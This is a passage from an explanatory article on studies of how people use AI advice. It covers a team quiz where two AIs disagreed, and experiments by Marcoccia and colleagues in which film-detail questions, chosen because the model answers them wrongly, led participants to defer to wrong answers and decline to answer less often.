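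The players made their worst mistakes when one AI repeated their team's wrong answer and the other AI gave the right one. In those cases, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 percent of the time. The AIs' confidence scores were little help, because picking the more confident side in a disagreement worked about as well as guessing. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers. But the question writers had looked for questions on which people and AIs had different weaknesses, and complementarity is easier to achieve on such questions than on ordinary ones.

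### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

Researchers can also choose questions that a model is likely to get wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

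Without money at stake, people got 27.5 percent of the questions right when they had no AI and 9.2 percent when they could use it. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it. People also admitted ignorance less often with AI. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent with it. The same thing happened when the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

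Three of the experiments also tested incentives. They paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one and left their pay unchanged if they declined to answer. With these incentives, the share of questions that participants with AI got right rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, and they asked the AI less often when asking was optional. But in the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI still got only 16 percent right and declined 8 percent. That works out to an average loss of 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI.

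Deferring to the AI may have been sensible in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, even though its advice was usually wrong. Someone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly has good reason to trust it on the next one, and nothing in the task revealed the AI's errors. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the deference can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but they base this on how often the advice was wrong, which participants didn't know. The ideal decision-maker in the framework by Guo and colleagues might also have followed the AI until it had evidence that these questions were unusual.

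Such questions can show how people react to a fluent wrong answer and whether they notice that it is wrong, which they mostly did not. They can't show whether the AI helps on average, because that also depends on how often it is right and what people do then. Suppose that, on a wider set of film questions, people get 27.5 percent right alone, 9 percent when the AI is wrong and 85 percent when it is right. The AI would then help on average if it were right on more than about 24 percent of the questions. The 85 percent is invented because the experiment provides no figure for that case.

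Marcoccia and colleagues say that they did not aim to estimate how accurate AI assistants are, and that people may behave differently when the advice is usually right. The choice of model also matters. When they gave the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.
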